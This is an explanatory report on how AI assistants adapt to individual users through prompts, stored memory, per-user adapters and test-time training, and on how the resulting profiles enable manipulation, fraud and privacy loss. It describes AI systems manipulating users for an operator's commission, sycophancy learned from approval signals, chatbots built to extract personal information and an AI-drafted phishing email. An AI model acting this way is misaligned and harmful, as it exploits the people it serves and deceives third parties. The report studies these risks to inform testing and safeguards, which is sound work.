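# Test-time adaptation of language models and the misuse of personalised AI systems

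## The concern, and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write by training on very large amounts of text. Chat assistants, customer-service bots and companion apps run on such models, and many of them now adjust to the person using them. They store notes from earlier conversations, infer a profile of the user or, more rarely, change their own internal settings. Test-time adaptation is any change in a model's behaviour that comes from information the model receives while in use. "Test time" is the machine-learning term for the period of use after training and does not refer to safety testing. Adaptation to one particular person is called personalisation.

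A man might often tell an assistant about quarrels with his brother over their mother's care, and the assistant stores what he says. When he asks weeks later whether to take out a loan for a nursing home, the assistant takes into account, without his repeating it, that he already has credit-card debt, that he makes bad decisions when he feels guilty, and that his brother has offered to pay half. A good adviser would do the same. But if the company running the assistant earns a commission from a lender, it can use the same notes to sell more loans by having the assistant dwell on his guilt and omit his brother's offer. A fraudster who got hold of the notes could also write to him as the nursing home's accounts office and ask for a deposit by Friday.

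*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how a case like this can develop. Agreeable replies to a user in a recurring personal conflict bring the user back and draw out more sensitive details. Manipulation can follow if the assistant then uses the user's concerns to narrow their choices towards a concealed aim, even though each reply looks acceptable on its own. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a paper on making AI systems' long-term memory more useful, also warns that others could exploit the resulting profiles for surveillance, psychological profiling or targeted manipulation.

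### Weights, prompts and the fixed model

The models behind these assistants are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes until its output improves. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data after the main training, and it changes the weights again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a general model that developers train further on a large collection of X-rays and other radiological images. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogue 48 techniques for modifying an existing model in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. They note that "fine-tuning" can mean updating every weight, updating some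 while the rest stay frozen, or training a small add-on.

In ordinary use, the model's weights stay frozen, and the prompt, the text that the model receives, changes from one request to the next. Along with the user's latest message, the prompt usually contains the conversation so far and instructions from the operator, the company or person who deploys the model to others. Users do not normally see those instructions. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, and text outside it has no effect on the answer. Because the weights are frozen, the model can follow a conversation only if the surrounding software supplies the earlier turns again with each request. It can respond to a returning user as someone familiar only if the software also supplies stored text about that user, which is called user memory.

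Memory therefore belongs to the system, not the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Persistence is how long an adaptation lasts. Afdideh and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension because two changes that work in the same way can last for very different times. For example, a sentence about a user's debts may shape one answer if it appears in a single prompt, but if it is stored in a profile, it may shape every answer until somebody deletes it.

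Most safety testing was developed for models that retain nothing from one use to the next. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute tests a model supplied by its developer and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model with the same weights. The report therefore describes the model the public gets, and it stays valid until the next version. A frozen model is also much easier to study, since a second laboratory can repeat the tests on the same model.

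The essay contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Some programmers, usually with a legitimate reason, push back when CodeBot refuses a request. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, the threshold for refusing drifts over thousands of exchanges, without anyone attacking the model or deciding to change the threshold. After six months, the original test report no longer describes the model in use.

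The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes memory from this picture because stored notes do not change the weights. The distinction is important for anyone who has to repair the system, since they can delete a harmful document but cannot yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. It matters less to the user, because six months of notes can also make an assistant behave differently from the version tested with an empty memory. A fixed model has weights that do not change during use and carries nothing over between conversations, so an assistant with frozen weights and a long memory is not a fixed model. Even a fixed model adapts within a single conversation, because everything in the prompt affects the answer.

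### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides it by how the influence works. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason about the choice, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. Coercion differs from all of these because it removes options by force, while manipulation leaves the options in place and interferes with how the person chooses between them.

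Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is a change of belief or behaviour against the person's interests. On this view, manipulation can wrong people without leaving them worse off. For example, a scam email that its recipient deletes involves only process harm.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. One influential account treats hiddenness as its defining feature, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines it as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the objection that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss. A companion app that pleads with a lonely user not to log off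 also hides very little. A definition based on the target's reasoning can cover such cases, but applying it requires deciding which appeals to emotion weaken reasoning and which inform it. For example, a graphic warning about smoking appeals to fear and may give smokers no new information, yet it is not obviously manipulative.

Tailoring means choosing a message or approach based on what one knows about its target. Teachers and nurses do this routinely. It can be hard to judge whether a tailored message is manipulative, as two cases show.

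A surgeon telling an anxious patient about the risks of an operation gives him the 90% survival rate rather than the equivalent 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate. She had to put one figure first, but her choice can still count against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on a packed subway train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. So the surgeon's reasons matter, and so does what she does next. If the patient is too frightened to take in the number in any other form, and she goes on to give him the other figure and answer his questions, the tailoring has helped him to think. If she chose the survival rate because it gets signatures, the same words look manipulative, even if the operation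 is in his interest.

The other case is a car salesman who remembers a customer's birthday. He openly wishes her a happy birthday and doesn't mention cars. He hopes she will like him, which is no reason to buy a car. But dressing up for a job interview also works by non-rational means, and few people would call that manipulation. Most people would accept the birthday greeting. They might object if he learned from his files that her husband had recently died, and told her that her husband would have wanted her to have the safer model. Even if everything he said were true, he would be using what he knows about her to make it painful to refuse.

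Social engineering is a term from computer security for deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. The glossary published by NIST, the US standards institute, has several definitions under *social engineering*. The narrow ones mention only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The broadest also covers fraud and unauthorised access, and includes the method of associating with the victim to win their trust. Phishing is a digital form of social engineering, and one NIST definition describes genuine-looking emails that ask for information or direct the reader to a fake website. Someone who phones a widow and pretends to be from her husband's pension fund is a social engineer, whereas a salesman who offers her a car he really is selling is not.

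### Three sources of harm

The man with the loan could be harmed in three ways, which differ in who is at fault and who could have prevented the harm.

A user may use the system to target someone else. Criminals can use AI-generated content to trick people into handing over money or sensitive information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a phishing email from a research study, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using an AI-written profile of the target. The email praises the recipient's recent paper on phishing detection, proposes a collaboration, and includes a deadline and a link. The adaptation here only needs to last for one answer. The target may have no account with the company that runs the model, has not consented, and cannot see the conversation that produced the message.

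An operator may use the system against its own users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats or to use AI sales agents on their websites. Neither practice is manipulative in itself, but the operator writes the instructions, controls the memory and profits from the sale. A filter that screens users' messages for malicious requests would not detect manipulation by the operator, because the user has asked an innocent question.

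Manipulation may also arise without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. Models learn by imitating human writing, some of which is manipulative. Developers also train systems on human feedback such as approval, clicks or watch time, and a system can score well by manipulating the people who supply it. A video recommender might steer viewers into a long series that they keep watching only because they have already put hours into it. In a chat assistant, the corresponding behaviour is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The paper distinguishes an incentive from the behaviour itself. An incentive exists when a behaviour would raise the system's reward during training, but limited data or ability may keep the system from ever acting on it.

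The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers to whether software without intentions can manipulate people: that manipulation never required intent, that it does require intent and so software cannot manipulate, that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) avoids the problem by defining deception by its effect, inducing false beliefs, and notes that this is broader than everyday usage, which requires intent. Intent matters a great deal for blame but less for deciding whether a product is safe to release, since the borrower is no better off if a training signal, rather than a manager, found his weak point. In practice, deliberate and accidental manipulation are also not always distinct. An operator who trains an assistant to maximise sales,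 and does not ask how it makes them, falls somewhere between the two.

### The argument

The case for treating adaptive systems as a safety problem of their own has four premises.

1. AI systems adapt to individual people while in use.
2. This adaptation yields usable knowledge of those people.
3. That knowledge makes harmful influence stronger or cheaper.
4. Tests and safeguards built for a fixed model miss part of the effect.

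The conclusion is that adaptive systems need further testing, safeguards and rules before release.

Whether stored information is usable to a fraudster depends more on its content than its amount. A year of conversation about football and gardening might be worthless, while a few details about a man's debts and his guilt about his mother could be useful.

Premise 3 compares an adapted system with the same system without adaptation. The adapted system's extra effect on people is called the adaptation uplift. The comparison is needed because language models may persuade people well while knowing nothing about them, which would be a reason to worry about language models in general but not about adaptation. The premise can also hold if adaptation only saves time. A fraudster gains if a model writes a letter in seconds that is no better than one he would have spent an afternoon on, because he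 can then send thousands.

Someone could grant all this and still reject premise 4. If testers can paste an invented user's history into a fixed model's prompt and see every effect that a year of real memory would have, existing methods need only more test cases. The conclusion also goes beyond the premises, because it assumes that whatever the tests miss is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of addressing it. The same notes that would help a lender's assistant exploit the man's guilt also help an honest assistant advise him well, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, measures against manipulation will probably also curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses.

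## How a language model adapts to a user while it is in use

A system can store what it has learned about a user in the current prompt, in notes outside the model, in a small set of extra weights for that user, or in the model's own weights. Engineers choose among these mainly on cost and speed, but the choice also determines how long an adaptation lasts and whether anyone can later read or remove it.

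### The current prompt

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A mechanism called attention lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones, so any sentence in the prompt can shift the probabilities. If a user pastes in five of her old emails and asks for a sixth, the draft will probably have her usual greeting and short sentences, although the model's weights have not changed. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning.

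Putting a user's history in the prompt takes no preparation, but it slows down every answer. With ordinary attention, the work for each new token grows with the amount of text before it (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, 2025). In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a model with about 7 billion weights took 32 milliseconds per request with no personal information and 462 milliseconds with the user's whole history in the prompt. Long prompts can also make answers worse. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, the Google researchers Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that quality falls as the prompt grows and that models favour examples near its beginning and end.

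The adaptation lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. During that time, anyone who can see the whole prompt can read all the information the system is using to adapt. This is usually the operator, not the user.

### User memory

The software carries an adaptation into a later conversation by extracting information from the old one, storing it, selecting what seems relevant to a new request, and reinserting it into the prompt. In the example of the man whose assistant knows about his mother's care, a language model reads the transcript of one of his conversations and writes a note that his brother has offered to pay half. The software files the note under his account. When he asks about a loan weeks later, a search program ranks his notes by how well they match the question, and the software puts the best matches above the question in the prompt. The model then treats the note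 like any other text in the prompt.

Each step can lose information. The extracting model may record the debt and leave out the offer. The search may miss the offer because the man typed "loan" where the note has "brother". Tan and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of how much selection matters. Across classification tasks, such as predicting how a particular user would tag a film, the model was right 50.5% of the time without any history, 50.7% with two past items retrieved by matching words, 56.5% with a written profile, and 57.5% with the full history.

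ChatGPT's successive designs show how the extraction step has changed. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, the "saved memories" of April 2024 relied on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and automatically selects what to keep. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process and also revises old entries. After the trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

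The important change for users is that ChatGPT can now save information without being asked. Under the first design, they mostly had to request it. Now a remark about a divorce, made while asking for help with a spreadsheet, can enter memory. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because people no longer have to explain themselves from scratch, and it has evidence that the feature works better. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives company figures showing that factual recall rose from 67.9% for the 2025 system to 82.8% for the 2026 system, while adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

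Memory consists of text, so people can read it, but they may not see all of it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users get a summary of what ChatGPT may use about them, but according to the page, the summary can omit details. A list of sources under an answer may also omit some of what influenced the answer.

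Deleting what ChatGPT remembers about a user can take several steps. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but does not delete the original information. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a fact completely, a user has to find and delete it wherever it appears in the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

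### A separate adapter for each user

An adapter stores what the system has learned as numbers instead of sentences. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and each layer of the network multiplies its input by several of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix alone and adds a correction:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the input to the layer, a list of d_in numbers, and h is the output, a list of d_out numbers. W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d_out rows and d_in columns. A has r rows and d_in columns, and reduces the input to r numbers. B has d_out rows and r columns, and expands these to d_out numbers. The rank, r, is much smaller than d_in or d_out. The adapted layer behaves as if its matrix were W₀ + BA, but only A and B need to change.

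Suppose that W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, which Tan and colleagues used, A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights each. Together they have 65,536, or one for every 256 in W₀. A full adapter contains such a pair for many of the model's matrices, but is still small enough for an operator to store one for each customer and attach it when that customer logs in. Because the correction can act along only r directions, a low-rank adapter suits modest changes of habit or style better than a large body of new facts.

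The direct way to make one is to train it. The system takes a user's past requests and responses, then repeatedly has the model predict each response and adjusts A and B to reduce the errors. It must do this for every user, and again whenever a user's preferences change. Training is hardly possible on a phone because it needs far more memory than running the model does. Augenstein and colleagues put the memory of a high-end phone at 12 to 16 gigabytes, of which the compressed weights of one typical on-device model take up 3.2.

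A hypernetwork, a second neural network that outputs weights for the first, avoids the per-user training. In Tan and colleagues' system, Profile-to-PEFT, the base model summarises the user's history, and the software adds a few past items relevant to the current request. Another model condenses this profile into a list of numbers. For each position in the base model, the hypernetwork takes this list and the position's label and produces A and B. To train it, the researchers generated adapters from people's earlier histories and scored the adapted model on what those people did next. The trained hypernetwork can make an adapter for a new user in a single pass, 33 times faster than training one.

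The generated adapters did about as well as the slower methods, averaging 58.0% accuracy on the classification tasks, against 56.8% for individually trained adapters and 57.5% for the full history in the prompt. A request took 40 milliseconds, compared with 462 for the full history. The hypernetwork improved steadily with more varied training users but only a little with more of them. This suggests that it bases a new user's adapter partly on what it learned from similar people, so some of what the adapter encodes about the user may be a good guess.

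In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) later compared the adapters that Profile-to-PEFT generated for different people and found them almost identical, with a similarity score of 0.998, where 1 means that two adapters point in the same direction. A system can evidently score well on a personalisation benchmark by learning what people generally do. To check for this, Xie and colleagues also gave their model the wrong person's history and counted how often the right person's history produced better results. Any claim that a system has learned about a particular person needs a control of this kind.

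Their own system, WASP, updates the adapter during use. It keeps a fixed-size block of numbers for each user, called the user state. When a new batch of interactions arrives, the system blends the old state with a standard starting state in learned proportions, uses attention to add information from the new text, and converts the result into an adapter. It does not use the older text again. WASP can also save computation by tracking how badly the current adapter predicts the user's new responses compared with the unadapted model, and updating only when the accumulated total passes a threshold.

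WASP can therefore keep adapting to a user with little storage or computation. The stored data stay at 8.7 megabytes per user however long the history grows. After 20,000 tokens of history, retraining an adapter took over 100 times as much computation as a WASP update. The updates also seem to keep up with changes in a user's preferences. In a partly artificial test with film preferences, WASP got 100% of the preferences that researchers had revised and 99.7% of the unchanged ones right, compared with 32.9% and 89.8% for an update modelled on an earlier method.

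The gains depend heavily on the task. WASP averaged 74.2% accuracy on classification, compared with 62.5% for the same base model with the full history in its prompt. On writing tasks, a score that counts words shared with the person's real text rose only from 0.360 without personalisation to 0.370. The benchmarks use material such as film tags, product ratings, headlines and reviews. The results show that a few megabytes can hold a person's regular habits, but not whether that much data could hold something a lender's assistant might exploit, such as what makes a borrower feel guilty.

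If an adapter could encode something like a line about guilt, it would be harder to find there than in a note, because an auditor can't read an adapter and has to infer its contents from the model's answers. Deleting the whole adapter removes its effect completely, since the base weights, W₀, never changed. Removing one fact is harder. With Profile-to-PEFT, the operator could edit the profile and generate a new adapter. WASP blends each batch into the last, so the operator would have to start again from an empty state and replay the history without the offending part, which is possible only if someone kept the history.

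### Test-time training

Test-time training changes weights in the model as text comes in. It trains the model to predict the next token, as in the original training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a worse prediction gives a higher loss. If that token is "Neil" and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. At 5%, it is about 3.0.

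The update rule is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Tandon and colleagues first write the update for single tokens, but it is easier to follow if t counts the turns of a conversation. Wₜ₋₁ is then the weights before the update, and ℓₜ is the average loss on the text of turn t. The gradient, ∇ℓₜ, points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

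The man with the loan might use an assistant built this way. He first writes that his mother is in hospital and that his brother Neil won't pick up the phone. The assistant answers with its starting weights, W₀. The system then has the model predict each token of his message from the tokens before it and updates the weights once, giving W₁. This makes words like "Neil" and "hospital" slightly more probable in similar text. Next he asks what nursing homes cost. The assistant answers with W₁, and the system updates the weights again, giving W₂. He then asks for help writing to his brother, and the assistant answers with W₂. Even if his first message no longer fits in the context window, it has slightly changed the weights, so the draft may be a little more likely to call the brother Neil or to sound like the man.

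One small step on a few sentences would not reliably teach the model a name. More steps or a larger η would make the name more likely to stick, but at a greater risk of disturbing whatever else those weights encode, including the model's trained refusals. The operator decides whether to keep the updated weights. If the system returns to W₀ when the user closes the window, the adaptation lasts for one conversation. If it saves the weights under his account, his next conversation starts with a slightly different model, and he has no written note about Neil to find.

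The best-developed version so far is End-to-End Test-Time Training, which Tandon and colleagues designed so that a model could use a very long text without looking back over all of it for every new token. Attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, and weight updates retain information from earlier text. Ordinary training prepares weights to be used unchanged, which makes them a poor starting point for such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore had the model update itself on each training text, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights so that the updates would reduce this loss further.

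A small experiment shows how much updating a model while it is in use depends on training that prepares the weights for those updates. The model had no attention, so it could use only the previous token as input, but it updated its weights as it processed the text. The updates barely helped when it started from ordinary weights, but when it started from prepared ones, it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

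The main system updates its weights about once every 1,000 tokens, changing only some layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of these layers has a frozen layer beside it to protect what the model learned in its original training. On texts of 128,000 tokens, a version with 3 billion weights predicted the next token better than a comparable model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. It kept its advantage as texts got longer, while two other designs that also compress earlier text fell behind.

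When the model compresses text, it keeps the gist but loses details, a trade-off Tandon and colleagues accept. A model with full attention can go back to the exact words. Other designs are meant to recover some of that precision. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy at finding a passkey hidden in texts eight times longer than those the model trained on. It distinguishes fast weights, which change as the text comes in, from slow weights, which stay fixed after training. The largest models in its main experiments had 1.3 billion weights.

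None of this yet amounts to learning about a person. A long document is mostly about one subject, each update can be checked immediately against the next page, and the changed weights are no longer needed when the document ends. A person sends a few messages a day on unrelated subjects, such as a boiler, a spreadsheet and a funeral, and what they say in March is useful in June only if the model retains it through hundreds of unrelated updates. WASP is designed to adapt to people, but Xie and colleagues leave to future work the case where the relevant cues are sparse and surrounded by unrelated dialogue.

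The mechanics are also less suited to adapting to a person. The model updates once per 1,000 tokens, so the man's three short messages might never trigger an update. Once the model has written enough text to fill a batch, it also trains on its own output, so in a long conversation it would learn from its own advice as well as his words. The training objective is to predict the next token, and a model that does this well for one man has learned his vocabulary and preoccupations. Training on his messages teaches it only indirectly what would help or persuade him.

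### How the four compare

| Where the adaptation sits | How long it lasts | Cost | What people can inspect | What people can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | Until the text leaves the prompt | No preparation, but longer text slows every answer | All of it, with access to the full prompt | Any passage |
| User memory | Until someone deletes it or the system revises it | Background processing and a somewhat longer prompt | Readable notes, though a user's summary may be incomplete | Single facts, if every copy goes |
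| Per-user adapter | As long as the operator keeps the file | High to train, low to generate, little delay per answer | Numbers, which auditors must interpret through the model's answers | The whole adapter; a single fact means rebuilding it |
| Test-time training | One document or conversation, unless the operator saves the weights | A training step for each batch of text | Numbers, as with an adapter | All changes, by restoring the starting weights; no reliable way to remove one fact |

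Testers can paste an invented user's history into the prompt of a fixed model. This comes close to real use for systems that adapt through the prompt or user memory, provided that the testers also reproduce how the system extracts and selects its notes. It is not enough for systems that use an adapter or test-time training, because the history then changes the model's weights, and testers would have to run the actual update to see its effect.

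### Adapting to a workplace or a dialect

All four methods can also fit a model to a setting that many people share. Augenstein and colleagues give the example of someone who writes to friends in a regional vernacular and to coworkers in formal English. A model on that person's phone could learn both registers, which other people also use. Augenstein and colleagues would put lasting traits like these in an adapter, leaving room in the prompt for what a single request needs, such as the details of a party invitation.

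A model can learn more from an organisation than from a single user. An assistant that can search a firm's documents will pick up its project names, forms of address and who approves which payments, but only while the relevant pages are in the prompt. Engram, a start-up, wants to put this knowledge into the model's weights. *Memory and Continual Learning*, Sequoia Capital's podcast page about Engram's founders, describes the aim as a model that knows a company the way someone who has worked there for several years does.

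Training weights that a whole firm shares can expose information to employees who aren't allowed to see it, a problem that doesn't arise with one person's notes. A document store can check whether a user has permission to open a file before returning its contents, but this check is no longer possible once training has mixed the file into the shared weights. A junior employee's question might then bring out information from the personnel department. The model can also reveal a good deal about individuals. For example, if it has learned how members of the finance team write to one another, it can write like one of them.

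### Longer thinking is a different thing

Assistants can also use more computation to answer a question, for example by writing out intermediate reasoning or by drafting several replies and choosing one. Researchers call this test-time compute, a term easily confused with test-time training. It requires no information about the user, works the same way for everyone, and carries nothing over to the next conversation.

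Longer reasoning and personalisation can still interact. Even with the borrower's notes in the prompt, a model may need to reason for longer to connect his debts with his brother's offer or with his guilt. The personal part of that answer comes from the notes. A fair measurement of adaptation uplift would therefore give the model the same time to reason with and without the notes. Otherwise, the measured uplift might include an effect of longer reasoning.

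### What companies had deployed by late 2026

User memory is now a standard feature of the main assistants. OpenAI says it has provided memory in ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of users over several years. It released the 2026 version first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts within weeks.

In March 2026, Anthropic extended memory to all users of its assistant Claude, free and paid. A guide from Syracuse University explains that Claude extracts details such as a person's role and preferences after each chat and keeps them as a running summary. According to Anthropic, memory is on by default for individual accounts and for each member of most organisations that join from 31 October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a setting that lets Claude save sensitive topics, with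 a notice each time. Even with that setting on, Claude does not store government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

Neither company's memory feature requires separate weights for each customer. If a personal user leaves a setting on, OpenAI may also use their chats and remembered information to improve its models, but all users share those models.

Other companies sell services that let developers change a model's weights. Thinking Machines lets developers further train its open model Inkling on its customisation service, Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a similar service, the River API, that customises open models with LoRA. In both cases a developer adapts a model to a purpose and may then serve the same adapted weights to every customer. A developer could also use these tools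 to train one adapter per customer, but the obstacle is mostly the cost of training each one, which hypernetworks are meant to remove.

Several start-ups want models that keep learning in use. Adaption Labs has raised $50 million to build such models, and its co-founder Sara Hooker dismisses elaborate prompting as "prompt acrobatics" (Fortune, 2026). *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, November 2026) describes First Person Labs, a seven-month-old company that aims for closer personalisation than the memory in ChatGPT or Anthropic's coding tool provides. In a press release on VCAonline, Engram promises models that become more specialised the more an organisation uses them. Its work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

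The closest thing to a consumer product with personal weights is a phone app from PIN AI, which runs an open model on the user's device. On launch day, VentureBeat presented it as an option for people who want a model that retrains itself to fit their preferences, but that description is much weaker evidence than a measured change in the model's behaviour.

The main assistants therefore adapt to a user through stored text, and updating weights for each individual is still at the research stage. Profile-to-PEFT and WASP learned from recorded histories in benchmark datasets, using a model with about 7 billion weights. End-to-End Test-Time Training learned from documents, using a model with 3 billion. Cost is the obstacle that has shrunk fastest. Small companies, including those that earn commissions, can afford a system that needs 8.7 megabytes per person and no individual training.

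## What an adaptive system can find out about a person

An assistant could learn about the borrower's credit-card debt in four ways. He might tell the assistant about it while asking for help with a budget. The assistant might infer it because he keeps asking what happens to people who make only the minimum payment. It might read about it in his bank's emails, if he has connected his email account. Or it might detect strain in his voice that suggests something is wrong. A camera can also measure a person's pulse without their noticing.

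Users know what they have told the system, and it is probably true. They may not realise that the software has opened emails from their bank. An inference can be wrong, since a strained voice might only mean that the user has a cold, and the user may never get the chance to correct it. Research on chat assistants deals mostly with what users state and what models infer from it.

### What people tell an assistant

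People tell chat assistants a lot about themselves, usually in passing. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used Llama 3.3, an open model, to classify 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model marked 34.5% of them as containing personal information. Few of these messages gave the person's age or gender. A quarter concerned work or education, 12% mood or personality, and 6% money. Half the users had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

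An operator can also design an assistant to get people to reveal personal information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) studied such chatbots in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. According to King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, they can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has studied the harder case of people trying to withhold information. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, its researcher Anna Gausen describes games of deception with 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to share information if they thought their partner was an AI. Gausen calls the systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but gives no success rates. The players also had much less to lose than someone guarding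 a bank password.

### What ChatGPT's memory contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. The researchers recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, and gave it to the researchers. The files record each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could match every memory to the message just before it. The memories came from 65 of the 80 participants.

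ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request that the researchers could detect. They searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they would have missed requests worded differently. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in several languages, allowed for typing errors, and found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

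Both studies covered the older saved-memories feature, not the later dreaming process. OpenAI described the older feature as relying on strong cues, but users rarely asked ChatGPT explicitly to save something. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and users could review and delete them, so the rarity of explicit requests does not mean that ChatGPT saved things secretly or against its rules.

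Dash and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to label what the entries contained. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of entries, and especially sensitive data, such as health information, in 7%. Of the participants, 91% had some personal data in memory and 35% had health information. These labels are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them on personal data only 74% of the time.

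GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. The category is broad, and nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be as ordinary as a preference or a goal. Other entries would be more useful to a fraudster. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family and wanted more companionship. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

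The model and the researchers agreed 93% of the time on psychological labels. But emotions appeared in only about 7% of entries, so someone who never applied the emotion label would also have been right about 93% of the time.

The paper's claim that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users said also needs care, because the figure comes from counting how many of the words in a memory appear anywhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words anyway. GPT-4o's ratings of whether each memory followed from the conversations are a better guide. It classed 77% as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one of the weak cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana.

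So this memory was mostly a record of what people had said, with few clever deductions. That does not protect the borrower, who has told the assistant about both his guilt and his brother's offer.

A memory can also mislead when the original statement was true. Zaman and Hoque found that when people asked about temporary symptoms, ChatGPT recorded them as lasting traits, such as "has a persistent dry cough". They classed 41% of the memories as health disclosures, but most of those recorded only background such as age or occupation. They rated 82% of all the memories as posing no privacy risk and about 4% as posing a high or extreme risk.

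### What models can infer

By 2023, language models could infer personal attributes from people's public Reddit posts with high accuracy. Profiling someone from their posts had previously needed a human reader, but now an attacker only had to collect the posts and paste them into a standard prompt. Small clues may be enough for a model to guess someone's age, location or occupation, and *Beyond PII* (2025) gives the examples of a favourite restaurant, weekend activities and workplace jargon. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) adds that separate disclosures can combine to reveal things that users do not expect.

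Zaman and Garimella tested how well a model can infer personal traits that people do not state. They took the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users, removed messages in which Llama 3.3 detected an explicit statement about things like age, gender or religion, and had the same model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model puts people in the wrong group or misses people who belong in a group. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

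The first 5% of a person's history was typically enough to infer their country and gender. Language sometimes made country easy to infer, since a person who writes in Portuguese is probably not from Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella note that the best proprietary models might recover more than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024.

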